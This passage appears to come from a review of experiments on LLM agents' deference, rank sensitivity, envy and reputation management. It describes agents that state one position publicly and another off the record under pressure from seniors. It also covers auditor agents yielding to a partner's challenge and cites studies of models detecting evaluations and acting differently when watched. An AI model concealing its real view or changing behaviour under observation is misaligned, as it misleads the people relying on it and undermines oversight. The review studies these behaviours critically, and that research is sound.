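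Some models earned more when they had to predict the employer's moves, even though they predicted poorly. DeepSeek's model did no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so having to predict may have helped partly by breaking up a monotonous pattern.

Sohail and colleagues also set GPT-5 against programs that played a version of rock-paper-scissors at three depths of reasoning. GPT-5 outscored people at every depth and did best against the most sophisticated program, while people did slightly worse against that program than against the simpler ones. The conditions somewhat favoured GPT-5, which had the record of play in its prompt and could reason before answering, while people had three seconds to choose.

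Good play does not establish that a model knows what its opponent is thinking. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested playing skill and knowledge of the opponent's beliefs separately, using a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The opponents were programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. GPT-5.4 looked at recorded matches from one player's side and estimated the probability the opponent assigned to that player making a particular move next. Its typical error was about 16 percentage points (mean squared error 0.027), compared with 11 (0.013) for always answering 50 per cent.

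GPT-5.4's choices matched the best response 67 per cent of the time, rising to 96 per cent when the researchers supplied the opponent's actual beliefs. When they supplied the rules by which the opponents updated their beliefs, the model could usually work out the probabilities of the opponents' next moves almost exactly. So it could calculate with beliefs and act on them, but had trouble inferring them from behaviour.

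The study is small, with 54 decisions in each version of the supplied-beliefs comparison. The constant guess was also hard to beat, because the opponents' expectations seldom moved far from 50 per cent in such short matches. The result is still relevant to the tenure example, in which the prompt supplied the senior coauthor's views.

### Judging why others say what they say

Agents that look after their own standing also have to interpret statements by others who are doing the same. In Morris's model, the listener discounts advice from someone who may be biased. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models do the same.

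In their first experiment, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second player then saw either a number the first had offered as advice or, secretly, the first player's answer. Only the advice could have been an attempt to mislead. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved less towards advice than towards a secretly observed answer, and further when the players shared rewards than when they competed. Reasoning step by step made the models more trusting in every condition. In three of four cases, the models moved more than 60 per cent of the way to the other player's number, whereas people in the original version of the experiment moved about a third of the way.

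A second experiment compared models with a formal account of how much a listener should believe a recommendation. It assumes that the speaker wants to maximise

R = λR(listener) + (1 − λ)R(speaker)

where λ is the speaker's benevolence. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about what the listener gains, and one with λ = 0 cares only about their own gain, such as a commission. The listener works backwards from the recommendation, using what they know of the speaker's benevolence and incentives. When short scenarios stated both plainly, models without extended reasoning gave judgments that correlated above 0.9 with people's and above 0.78 with the formal account. Reasoning models were less consistent, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72 with the formal account.

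The correlations fell below 0.2 when Wu and colleagues used 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube videos. Prompts that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results substantially. These models could use a motive when it was pointed out to them but often missed it in ordinary text, much like GPT-5.4 with its opponents' beliefs. In a group discussion, a colleague's reason for agreeing with the boss is usually unstated, which matters for any agent trying to estimate what the group privately thinks.

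### Adding theory of mind to the prompt

If theory of mind affects social behaviour, prompting a model to think about other minds should change what it does. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested this with the ultimatum game in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. One agent proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In this version, the agents had up to five rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed.

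Each agent had an assigned disposition (greedy, fair or selfless) and one of five instructions: decide without reasoning; think step by step; consider its own beliefs, desires and intentions; consider the other agent's; or consider both. The researchers call thinking about oneself "zero-order" theory of mind and thinking about the other agent "first-order". Over 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, they measured how far each agent departed from what they would expect of a person with its disposition.

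When Yadav and colleagues reanalysed the results to allow for games not being independent of one another, most of the effects of reasoning disappeared, while the effects of the assigned dispositions largely survived. In the original analysis, the best kind of reasoning appeared to depend on the agent's role. Opening offers were closer to the expected share by 0.16 on the study's scale when agents thought about the other agent than when they thought step by step. The improvement was almost as large, 0.14, when agents did no reasoning at all. Agents deciding whether to accept did best when they considered both sides, with an improvement of 0.25.

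The study is therefore better evidence that agents follow their assigned characters than that the order of theory of mind matters. Even the characters had a limited effect, since greedy proposers typically ended up with 60 to 64 per cent of the money, when the researchers expected at least 70. In their instructions, the researchers never asked an agent what the other might think of it, so the study doesn't test the kind of belief that concern for reputation depends on.

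Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) come closer to testing reputation in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. In their simulation, which used GPT-4o throughout, an agent watches someone with $10 refuse to share any of it. The watcher can pay $2 to reduce the selfish player's winnings by $6. A new agent then decides how much money to entrust to the watcher. The amount triples, and the watcher decides how much to return. Among people, punishing a selfish stranger at one's own expense signals trustworthiness, and others respond with more trust.

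Cross and colleagues built up their agents one component at a time, which makes it possible to see some of what each contributed:

- **Personas.** Without them, every agent punished. The researchers then gave the agents biographies and traits, ranging from an altruistic charity director to a ruthless executive, and some stopped punishing. Personas also account for punishers being more trustworthy in fact. With personas alone, punishers returned 59 per cent of the money and non-punishers 49 per cent.
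- **Theory of mind.** This component was a prompt to consider what kind of person the partner was and how they might respond. Without it, choosers ignored the partner's record, sending 48.5 per cent of their money to punishers and 48.0 per cent to non-punishers. With it, they sent 50.0 and 41.0 per cent. The prompt gave punishment its value as a signal, mostly by making choosers warier of agents that had not punished.

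In the best-known result, 64.8 per cent of watchers punished when they knew that the chooser would learn of their decision, compared with 48.9 per cent when they knew that it would stay private (N = 400). These agents had both personas and the theory-of-mind prompt, and Cross and colleagues do not report the same comparison for agents with personas alone. The gap of 16 percentage points therefore can't be attributed to theory of mind. The drop from 100 per cent to 64.8 per cent can't be either, because personas alone were enough to end the uniform punishment.

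The gap is still evidence that an audience affects how often agents pay to look fair. Cross and colleagues attribute the gap to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained in private to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. The second claim is harder to accept because each persona came with a stated tendency to cooperate, so an agent playing an altruist had a scripted reason to punish in private.

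It is also unclear whether reputation repaid its cost. If choosers started with $10, punishing brought in about 90 cents more, which tripled to $2.70. Punishers kept about 45 per cent of what they received, so they spent $2 to gain about $1.20. They lost money on average, but they could not have known this in advance and may have expected a better return. The researchers would have had to vary what the chooser's trust was worth to distinguish a wish for standing from a poor investment.

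A second simulation in the same study did change what agents were trying to achieve. Groups of four contributed to a shared fund over six rounds, and in one condition they could send notes about each other to future partners. Out of a possible 60 points, agents with personas and the theory-of-mind prompt contributed 27.4 without gossip and 35.5 with it. GPT-4o also contributed more under gossip without either component, going from 24.5 to 31.9. The effect was much larger when the researchers added an instruction to maximise earnings selfishly, with contributions of 12.5 without gossip and 30.4 with it. These agents managed their reputations strategically, giving generously mainly when it would be reported, but they had been instructed to be strategic.

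### The abilities that managing a reputation requires

To manage its reputation without such help, an agent would need to track what others know and reveal or withhold information accordingly. GPT-5 can do this in Slater and colleagues' rooms, and so can the best reasoning models in Ackerman's game, some of which also lie selectively. The agent would also need to allow for other people's motives. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so to some extent in a simple game, but models did this badly when the motives were hidden in real advertisements.

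It would also need to discover what its evaluators value. The models o1 and o3 failed to do this for a target that revealed nothing. Neither result is much evidence about newer models, given how quickly performance improved on Ackerman's tasks, but none of the other studies here shows a newer model succeeding.

The ability most specific to reputation is forming an accurate belief about how one is seen. GPT-5 played the inspection game as though it considered what the employer expected of it, whereas GPT-5.4 was less accurate than a constant guess when it had to state an opponent's expectation. In both tests, the expectation was about the next move. An evaluator's opinion of an agent's competence or honesty, by contrast, builds up over many actions and depends on the evaluator's standards. A direct test would have an agent work for an evaluator with unstated standards and check whether the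 agent could tell how its standing had changed after each piece of work.

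## Experiments that assign rank or offer advancement

The abilities described so far would help an agent manage its standing, but an agent that has them may not use them this way. Experiments can test this more directly by giving agents ranks or a chance to advance and observing how their behaviour changes.

### Junior and senior film critics

Barkett adapted an experiment from the sociology of small groups. According to expectation states theory, people working on a shared task use each other's rank to guess who will be good at it, even when rank has nothing to do with the task. They then defer more to those they expect to do well. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch tested this theory in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (1971) by telling 180 Air Force staff sergeants that their unseen partner was either a captain or a low-ranking airman. They said the partner came from a distant unit,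 so a captain could not give the sergeant orders.

On each trial, a sergeant judged whether a rectangle made of black and white pieces had more black or more white, saw the partner's supposed answer, and then gave a final one. The experimenters chose rectangles that were very hard to judge. They also stressed that taking advice was legitimate and that only the final answer mattered.

Sergeants who knew only their partner's rank kept their first answer 81 per cent of the time with an airman and 75 per cent with a captain. The difference was two answers in about 38, which is small compared with the variation between individuals. It grew to 88 against 74 per cent when sergeants also learned that people with high aptitude scores did better at the task, and that their own score was higher than the airman's or lower than the captain's. The theory attributes these results to informational influence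 and does not assume any wish for approval.

In Barkett's version, two fresh instances of language models read the same film review and each rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each then learned its partner's education, experience, achievements and institution, and learned that the partner would see the same details about it. Next, each saw both ratings. Each was then reminded that considering a partner's judgment was legitimate and that accuracy mattered most, and could keep or revise its rating. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating toward its partner's by more than 0.01. Each condition had about 500 trials.

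| First agent | Second agent | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-3.5-turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | GPT-3.5-turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal rank | GPT-3.5-turbo, equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% |
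| GPT-4.1-nano, no rank given | GPT-3.5-turbo, no rank given | 75.8% | 75.4% |

The labels produced a clear hierarchy between two copies of the same model, with a gap of 35 percentage points. When the two models were different, they produced a hierarchy only if the stronger one, GPT-4.1-nano, was the senior. When Barkett gave the weaker model the higher rank, both models deferred about three-quarters of the time.

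### Rank, expertise and room to move

In an earlier pilot, Barkett gave the agents only credentials and descriptions of their expertise, and the gap was 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap was 35 points in this experiment, where he named one agent "senior expert and team leader" and the other "junior trainee", and stated whose judgment took precedence. He concludes that the models were mostly following an instruction about how to weigh two opinions. An agent could follow such an instruction whether or not it cared about rank.

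The word "expert" is also evidence about who is likely to be right, and other experiments show that models treat it as such. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), three proprietary models reversed more of their answers when an expert disagreed with them than when a source with no special expertise did. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that labels such as "expert" and "team lead" make models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give more weight to human experts than to other language models.

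In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) added a note in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, this overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers that had been correct. In three families of models, Kumar also removed a pattern of internal activity associated with sources, which reduced compliance with sources by 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing a pattern associated with users had far less effect on that compliance, so a general habit of agreeing with whoever is talking doesn't explain deference to authority very well.

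Some of this deference is reasonable. To separate respect for rank from trust in expertise, an experiment needs a rank that is irrelevant to the task, like the captain's. All of Barkett's ranks concerned skill at judging sentiment, so his experiment did not test his conclusion that models, unlike people, do not carry status over from one domain to another.

He explains the results for pairs of different models by saying that each model had some implicit sense of which was more capable, and that this overrode the labels. But the prompts never named the partner's model. GPT-4.1-nano also deferred far more to the weaker model than to a copy of itself, which is the opposite of what a sense of relative ability should produce.

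The way he counted deference may explain the difference more simply. An agent can move toward its partner's rating only if the two ratings differ, and two copies of one model will often give the same rating. Suppose any model moves toward its partner in 78 per cent of the trials in which they disagree. If two different models almost always disagree at first, each will defer in nearly 78 per cent of trials. If two copies disagree in only 55 per cent of trials, each will defer in 43 per cent (0.55 × 78). These inputs are invented, but they produce rates close to those for equal ranks in the table without any difference in willingness to defer. The size of the disagreement could matter too, since a larger gap makes it easier to move by more than 0.01.

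This objection does not affect the gap between the junior and senior copies, because both members of a pair face the same disagreement, but it does make the failed reversal less puzzling. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74 to 78 per cent of trials whatever its rank, so it may have ignored the labels. GPT-4.1-nano responded to being senior, but it already deferred in 76 per cent of trials at equal rank and may have had little room to defer more as a junior.

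The clearest result is therefore that one small model gave way less as a senior and more as a junior. GPT-4.1-nano was the smallest model in its family and GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, so newer models may behave differently. The experiment also offered the agents no advancement. Each pair met once, no one could promote the junior, and neither agent could gain or lose rank by changing a rating.

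### An auditor under pressure

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) used newer models and gave them something to gain. The agent played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer and had to estimate a reserve, such as the amount set aside for customers who might never pay. In one case the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team had calculated a range of $1.9 to $2.0 million. Wang measured every estimate on a scale from 0 (the company's figure) to 100 (the midpoint of the audit team's range).

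The agents' first estimates were sensible. When they had only management's explanation for the low figure, their average estimates ranged from 83 to 100. When supporting documents came with the explanation, the estimates moved toward the company's figure in all twelve settings, significantly in eleven. Each setting was one model with a given amount of reasoning, and the twelve covered eight models, including three versions of GPT-6 and three of Claude 5.5.

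Each agent then received a follow-up message, in a total of 9,050 follow-up trials. Usually, the sender called the estimate too high or too low and asked the agent to reconsider, without offering new information. This sender was the engagement partner (who runs the audit), another senior associate, a reviewer from a different firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Neutral messages only asked the agent to confirm or revise its work, to measure how far estimates drifted without a challenge.

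The partner's challenge shifted the average estimate significantly more than the neutral message did in nine settings, and the associate's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. The CFO's challenge had much less effect. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials, and Qwen3.8 in about a quarter.

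The best evidence that rank itself matters comes from Claude Sonnet 5.5. It lowered its estimate in 75 per cent of trials when the partner said the figure was too high, and raised it in every trial when the partner said it was too low. When a fellow associate sent the same messages, Sonnet changed its estimate in 6 per cent of the "too high" trials and in none of the "too low" trials. Its deference depended on who was speaking rather than on any argument, though it might still be reasonable, since a partner supervises the audit and presumably knows more.

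GPT-6 and Opus look less like subordinates trying to please. GPT-6 Sol, at its low reasoning setting, raised its estimate in 36 per cent of trials when the partner called it too low, but never lowered it when the partner called it too high. The other GPT-6 settings and Opus were similarly one-sided. An agent that wanted the partner's approval should have adjusted its estimate in both directions. These models seem to have treated a challenge as a reason to be more cautious. In most of these settings, a colleague of equal rank shifted their estimates about as much as the partner did.

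Wang argues that the agents' responses depend on whether the challenger has a stake in the outcome. The outside reviewer has none, and moved the agents at least as much as the associate did, despite belonging to another firm. The CFO does have a stake but, unlike the other challengers, is also the party under audit and is not an auditor. Wang's explanation also fits poorly with how the agents responded when the CFO called the estimate too low. The company had recorded a much lower figure, so the CFO was arguing against the company's own position, which ought to make the remark more credible. Opus raised its estimate in 33 per cent of trials when the associate called it too low and in none when the CFO did. It seems to have dismissed the opinion because it came from the CFO, without considering what the CFO had to gain by giving it.

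When agents revised their estimates, they usually justified the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of explanations. Someone who read only the final file would think the agent had changed its estimate through its own reasoning. Wang assumes that the challenger's influence must be informational because a language model has nothing to gain or lose. That may be true of the model, but the role it was playing included a boss and a career, and a model can act on the interests of its character.

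### Offers that made agents yield less

In some messages, the challenger also hinted at a reward. The partner "casually" added that the promotion round for manager was near and that the agent was the front runner. The CFO remarked that the company would be hiring an associate controller next year and had been impressed with the agent's work. These hints made the agents less willing to change their estimates in all twelve settings, significantly so in ten. If the agents wanted to advance, the hints might have had the opposite effect.

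Any added sentence makes a message longer and more casual, which might weaken a challenge, so Wang compared the hints with filler sentences of similar length. As filler, the partner mentioned that the team meeting had moved to Thursday afternoon and that someone had booked a conference room. The filler alone reduced the agents' movement in every setting. The hints reduced it further, but the additional effect was significant in only seven settings.

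The table shows how far selected settings moved in the direction the partner wanted, on the 100-point scale. The last two columns show how often the agents' explanations used words such as "threat", "independence" or "integrity".

| Setting | Challenge alone | With filler | With promotion hint | Promotion called a threat | Client's job called a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 7 | 5 | 2 | 43% | 100% |
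| GPT-6 Luna | 12 | 3 | 2 | 49% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25 | 10 | 2 | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31 | 9 | 0 | 42% | 58% |
| Gemma 4, with reasoning | 68 | 51 | 15 | 22% | 99% |

For Sonnet, the promotion hint appears to cut movement by 23 points, but news of a meeting accounts for 15 of them, leaving 8 for the hint itself. Without the filler as a comparison, the hint's effect would have looked almost three times as large.

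Praise may explain part of the remaining effect. Both hints complimented the agent, and an agent told that its work is excellent has less reason to think its estimate is wrong. Wang discovered this problem by accident. In the first version of the partner's filler, the partner had looked over the file and found the working papers in good order. This sentence offered no reward, but it made agents yield less. Compared with it, the hints significantly reduced movement in only four settings: Haiku, Gemma 4 with and without reasoning, and Qwen3.8 with reasoning. For GPT-6, Opus and Sonnet, the results cannot separate the effect of an offer from that of a compliment.

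The agents' explanations changed more clearly than their estimates. Across all settings, agents mentioned a threat in their explanations 59 percentage points more often with a hint than with filler, and escalated the matter 41 points more often. In one response to the CFO, Opus wrote, "The remark about recruiting me is a self-interest threat to my independence", although the role prompt had not mentioned independence.

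### Indifference to status, or a familiar ethics problem

An agent that resists a promotion hint may or may not value promotion, just as a person who turns down a bribe may still like money. If the agents had been indifferent to promotion and had seen nothing improper in the hint, they should have treated it much like the news about the conference room, but most of them noticed it and many reported it. They seem to have recognised a breach of professional ethics, and their reactions follow the rules of auditing closely. The profession's code lists a job with the client, but not promotion within the firm, as a threat to an auditor's independence. Opus called the job with the client a threat in every explanation and never described the promotion as one.

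Status-seeking is unusually hard to detect in auditing scenarios. Textbooks and professional exams contain many examples of finance chiefs who mention job openings to auditors, so a model that has learned the right answer can give it whether or not it seeks status. Opus and Sonnet did yield less after the promotion hint, even though they almost never called it a threat, but the compliment plausibly explains this for those two models.

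A status-seeking auditor might also have held firm, because the partner never made the promotion depend on changing the estimate. An associate already leading because of good work could damage their reputation by abandoning a sound figure for no reason. Yielding would improve their chances only if the partner rewarded agreement, and the agents had no information about whether the partner did. Varying what the partner is known to reward would make the two motives easier to tell apart, as with the senior coauthor who respects dissent.

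The agents may also have suspected that the scenario was a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that detects an evaluation might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because its actions have no real consequences. The agents' silence on the subject is weak evidence that they suspected nothing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two earlier Claude models. Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 per cent of the time when asked afterwards, but mentioned being evaluated without prompting in only 2.3 per cent of cases. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5 and 11.0 per cent respectively.

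However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. Suspicion of a test is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the auditors' resistance.

Offering agents advancement they can accept without breaking a rule is a better test of whether they value it. Career risk changes public statements in the debates between academics and other professionals run by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that agents became more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when their prompts set up an explicit competition, and hardly seemed competitive otherwise. Incentives can evidently change what agents say when they are part of the situation rather than introduced in a suspicious remark.

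### Paying to stay ahead of a rival

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested whether models would give up their own points to hold back a rival. Each model chose one of four options, which awarded points to itself and to another model. It was then told that it was leading or lagging, marginally or significantly, and could change its choice. Finally, it was told what the other model had supposedly chosen and could change its choice again. The experiment used eight models and three menus of options. Each cell below gives the model's own points, then its rival's, with the resulting lead in brackets.

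| Option | First menu | Second menu | Third menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

A model that cares only about its own points should always choose A. Choosing B gives it one point less and its rival at least five less, which puts it ahead. Choosing C or D reduces its own points further, and increases its lead only in the second menu. The researchers describe the menus as having a constant, an increasing and a decreasing gap, and say that in the second a model widens its lead by earning more, but the payoffs show that it does so by earning less.

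Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn with the first menu. Claude justified this as a positive-sum outcome that also gave it a modest advantage, but A would have earned the two players a combined 12 points, compared with 6 for B. Mistral Small 3.2, which the researchers class as the most cooperative model, also chose B reliably and appealed to fairness. B can be called fair, since it comes closer than C or D to giving both players positive scores, but each of these models gave up a point to finish ahead of a rival that would otherwise have beaten it. GPT-5-mini was more open about this, explaining that A would leave it "worse off comparatively".

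Llama 4 Maverick went furthest. With the second menu, it moved from moderate choices to ones that penalised its rival heavily, even at its own expense. The researchers' measure of self-interest needs care here. They calculate it as

T₁ = (most points available − points taken) / (most points available − fewest points available)

For option B in the first menu, the score is (5 − 4) / (5 − (−3)), or 0.125. The score rises as a model gives up its own points, although Ramamoorthy and colleagues call it "self-first" and describe high scores as self-interest. Llama's high scores, together with its high scores for reducing its rival's points, are therefore evidence that it sacrificed its own points. At the other end, Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Grok 3 mini as putting its own total first, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to what the rival did.

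In one transcript, Qwen3-30B began with A and switched to C after an aggressive move by its rival, giving up four points. The researchers call this spite. The switch is less convincing as a pursuit of rank, because whenever choosing C means giving up four points, B gives the same lead while giving up only one. Confusion can also look like envy. DeepSeek once defended choosing D by saying that it would get −3 and its rival −4, which it wrongly described as a one-point difference in the rival's favour.

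The game may also have led models to treat winning as the goal. The system prompt described a 100-point evaluation, and the next message told each model whether it was ahead or behind. In a contest, giving up one point to take five from an opponent is good play. The cue that a model was lagging significantly could help separate strategy from spite, because the researchers defined this as a deficit that no available choice could make up. A model playing only to win would then have no reason to keep giving up points to hurt its rival.

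Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models envy questionnaires adapted from ones for people. On a scale from 1 to 7, average ratings of envy toward better-performing models ranged from 4.73 to 6.73. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that it was "infuriating" for a lesser model to surpass it, yet it gave the most modest answers of the eight models when comparing itself with an imagined sibling. Questionnaire statements such as "It eats me up inside" already express the emotion, and the models had to write a reflection before rating them. The answers show that models can write in the voice of an envious person, which is weaker evidence of envy than a choice that loses them points.

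### How close each experiment comes to status-seeking

The table compares the three experiments on the four criteria for status-seeking.

| | Film reviews | Audit | Points game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the answer | Always the same | Always the same, though the challenger varies | Always the same |
| Value of standing | Nothing to gain | Hints of promotion or a job | Leading or lagging, with no reward for the lead |
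| Beliefs about evaluators | Partner's rank varies, but the partner judges nothing | Challenger wants a higher or lower figure | No evaluator |
| Cost to the agent | None | None measured, as the cases have no correct estimate | Its own points |

Only the points game measures a sacrifice, which the models made to get ahead of a rival, with no one there to admire their lead. The audit includes people whose respect would matter, and Sonnet's response to the partner is strong evidence that it is sensitive to rank. But the audit does not measure any sacrifice from giving in, and the prospect of promotion did not increase deference.

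None of the experiments varies who can see the agent's answer, so Sonnet's response to the partner could be either compliance or acceptance.

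## Experiments that compare public statements with off-the-record answers

An agent's answer can change because its view has changed or because someone is watching, and researchers can't distinguish these causes if they record only one answer. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore asked each agent for its position twice on every turn, once for its partner to read and once off the record, keeping the topic, the role and the discussion so far the same.

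### Two answers on every turn

In each debate, two agents running on the same model had five rounds to choose between two options, and their roles gave them opposing preferences. In the manuscript scenario, a junior academic leans towards submitting and a senior coauthor towards delay. In the second scenario, a manager on a promotion committee doubts that a candidate is ready, while a senior leader sponsors the candidate. In the third, the policy director of an environmental group worries that a climate bill lacks enforcement, while the chair of the group's coalition wants to endorse it. The researchers aimed the social pressure at the less powerful agent in each pair.

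On each turn, an agent produced four outputs in a fixed order: an off-the-record survey, an off-the-record statement, a public survey and a public statement. Only the public statement entered the shared history. Each statement had to begin with a decision, such as "endorse" or "do not endorse". The prompts contained no instructions to agree, persuade or win, and did not include the number of rounds remaining.

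Each scenario had five versions. The baseline gave the agents only their roles. Two versions added a reason for the targeted agent to side with its partner, one based on a past event and the other on a future one. For example, the manager learned either that the senior leader had once secured the manager's promotion or that the leader would soon help judge whether the manager was ready for the next one. The last two versions, again one past and one future, supported the position that the agent's role already favoured. In one, the junior academic had previously delayed a paper and seen a rival group publish first. Running each version of the three scenarios five times with each of ten models produced 750 debates.

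The researchers define divergence on a turn as

D = d(M_off, M_pub)

where M_off and M_pub are the off-the-record and public outputs and *d* measures how different they are. For the decisions, *d* is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The average of *D* is then the share of turns on which an agent took one side in public and the other off the record. To compare the rest of the text, the researchers removed the stated decisions and used a separate model to judge whether the two statements implied each other, contradicted each other or did neither.

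### How the pressure changed the answers

The targeted agent's two decisions differed on 2.8 per cent of turns in the baseline and on 39.9 per cent when the context favoured siding with the partner. Contradictions in the remaining text rose from 2.1 to 19.4 per cent. The partners, who faced no added pressure, contradicted their own public decisions on fewer than 3 per cent of turns in every condition.

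Backstory alone did not make the public and off-the-record answers differ. When the context supported the agent's role, the decisions differed on only 0.5 per cent of turns, because the agent had no reason to state a position other than the one it held. Two of the six supporting contexts mentioned a risk of dissenting. The policy director, for instance, read that opposing the bill could strain relationships, but also that funders and journalists might criticise groups that backed a weak law. Across the three future-oriented supporting contexts, the decisions differed on only 5 of 750 turns. The agents seem to have responded to the balance of consequences rather than to any mention of a risk.

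Models varied enormously. Claude Opus 4.6 diverged on 9.3 per cent of turns under both kinds of pressure, while Gemini 3.1 Pro diverged on 92.0 per cent when the pressure came from the past and 90.7 per cent when it came from the future. Opus might seem to have resisted, but Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also report how often the targeted agent sided with its partner in each channel. These are the figures for selected models under pressure from the future:

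| Model | Sided with partner in public | Sided with partner off the record | Decisions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |

In the baseline, Opus sided with its partner in public on 1.3 per cent of turns. Pressure raised this to 36.0 per cent, but its off-the-record answer usually changed too, which looks more like acceptance than compliance. Flash-Lite's public and off-the-record answers never diverged, although it sided with its partner on a third of turns. A low rate of divergence can therefore mean either that the pressure had little effect or that it changed both answers.

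A high rate of difference between public and off-the-record decisions does not always mean that the agent gave way in public. DeepSeek's decisions differed on 16 of 75 turns in this condition, and on 14 of those it held out in public but sided with its partner off the record. In one off-the-record answer, it gave the senior coauthor's influence over tenure as a reason to delay. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found a similar pattern in discussions of facts, where agents privately held a persistent attacker's false claim far more often than they publicly endorsed it.

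The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of public accommodation. Averaged over all ten models and both kinds of pressure, agents sided with their partner on 49 per cent of turns in public and 18 per cent off the record. This 31-point gap is smaller than the headline figure of 39.9 per cent, but still large. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports similar public conformity in bigger groups, at rates of 64 to 94 per cent among agents whose assigned beliefs conflict with a group norm.

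The published standard error of 1.3 points for the headline figure makes the result look more precise than it is. It is calculated as if all 1,500 turns were independent, but each debate supplied five of them and the results depend heavily on the model. A different set of ten models could easily produce a much higher or lower average.

### Past favours and future judges

An agent that wants standing should care more about someone who will judge it than about someone who has already done it a favour. The averages partly support this idea. Under pressure from the future, agents sided with their partner on 53 per cent of turns in public and 23 per cent off the record. Under pressure from the past, the figures were 44 and 13 per cent. Pressure from the future was associated with higher rates in both channels, but the gap between the channels was about 30 points under either kind of pressure.

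The off-the-record shift makes sense for the character, since a junior academic who wants tenure has a reason to prefer delay even when the senior coauthor can't hear. A past favour can work differently. The sponsor had already secured the manager's promotion, and the added context promised nothing more, but Flash-Lite explained its public vote off the record as a concession to personal loyalty. Repaying a debt is a social motive distinct from seeking status, and either can make public and private answers differ.

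The timing of the split helps to rule out persuasion as the only cause. The targeted agent always spoke first. In one debate over the climate bill, DeepSeek endorsed the bill in public and opposed it off the record on all five turns, including the first, when the chair had not yet argued and DeepSeek could anticipate the chair's view only from the prompt. In one promotion debate, by contrast, Flash-Lite at first opposed the candidate in both channels. After hearing the sponsor, it supported the candidate in public but still opposed the candidate off the record.

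### A goal the prompt did not state

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues use the term "latent objective emergence" for their finding that an agent begins to organise its decision around a social consideration that nobody gave it as a goal. The question is nominally whether a paper is ready, but the agent's answer comes to depend on a tenure committee. Off the record, GLM-5 wrote that "the tenure situation makes it personally necessary to advocate for delay".

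Some agents also reasoned about what their partners were hiding. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the coalition chair, attributed "likely private reservations" to the policy director. This was probably correct, since Gemini's targeted agents rarely agreed with their partners off the record. The inference was also easy, because the chair's prompt stated that the director's organisation had hidden its reservations during an earlier campaign and later received a large share of coalition funding. Applying that precedent to a new case requires a belief about another agent's concealed view, but Gemini did not have to detect the concealment from the director's words.

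The researchers use "objective" to describe a pattern in the text, and do not imply that the model has human-like motives or an internal goal of this kind. They present the quoted explanations as examples because such explanations did not appear in every model or condition. They also note that real workplaces are messier than their scenarios, and they did not test any remedy.

Even with these limits, the word "objective" suggests more independence than the agents showed. No instruction told the policy director to pursue funding, but the prompt warned that organisations that neglected unity would probably get none, and someone in that role would naturally want the money. The model's own contribution was to base the public answer on funding and the private one on the merits of the bill.

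### Pressure, order and the invitation to confess

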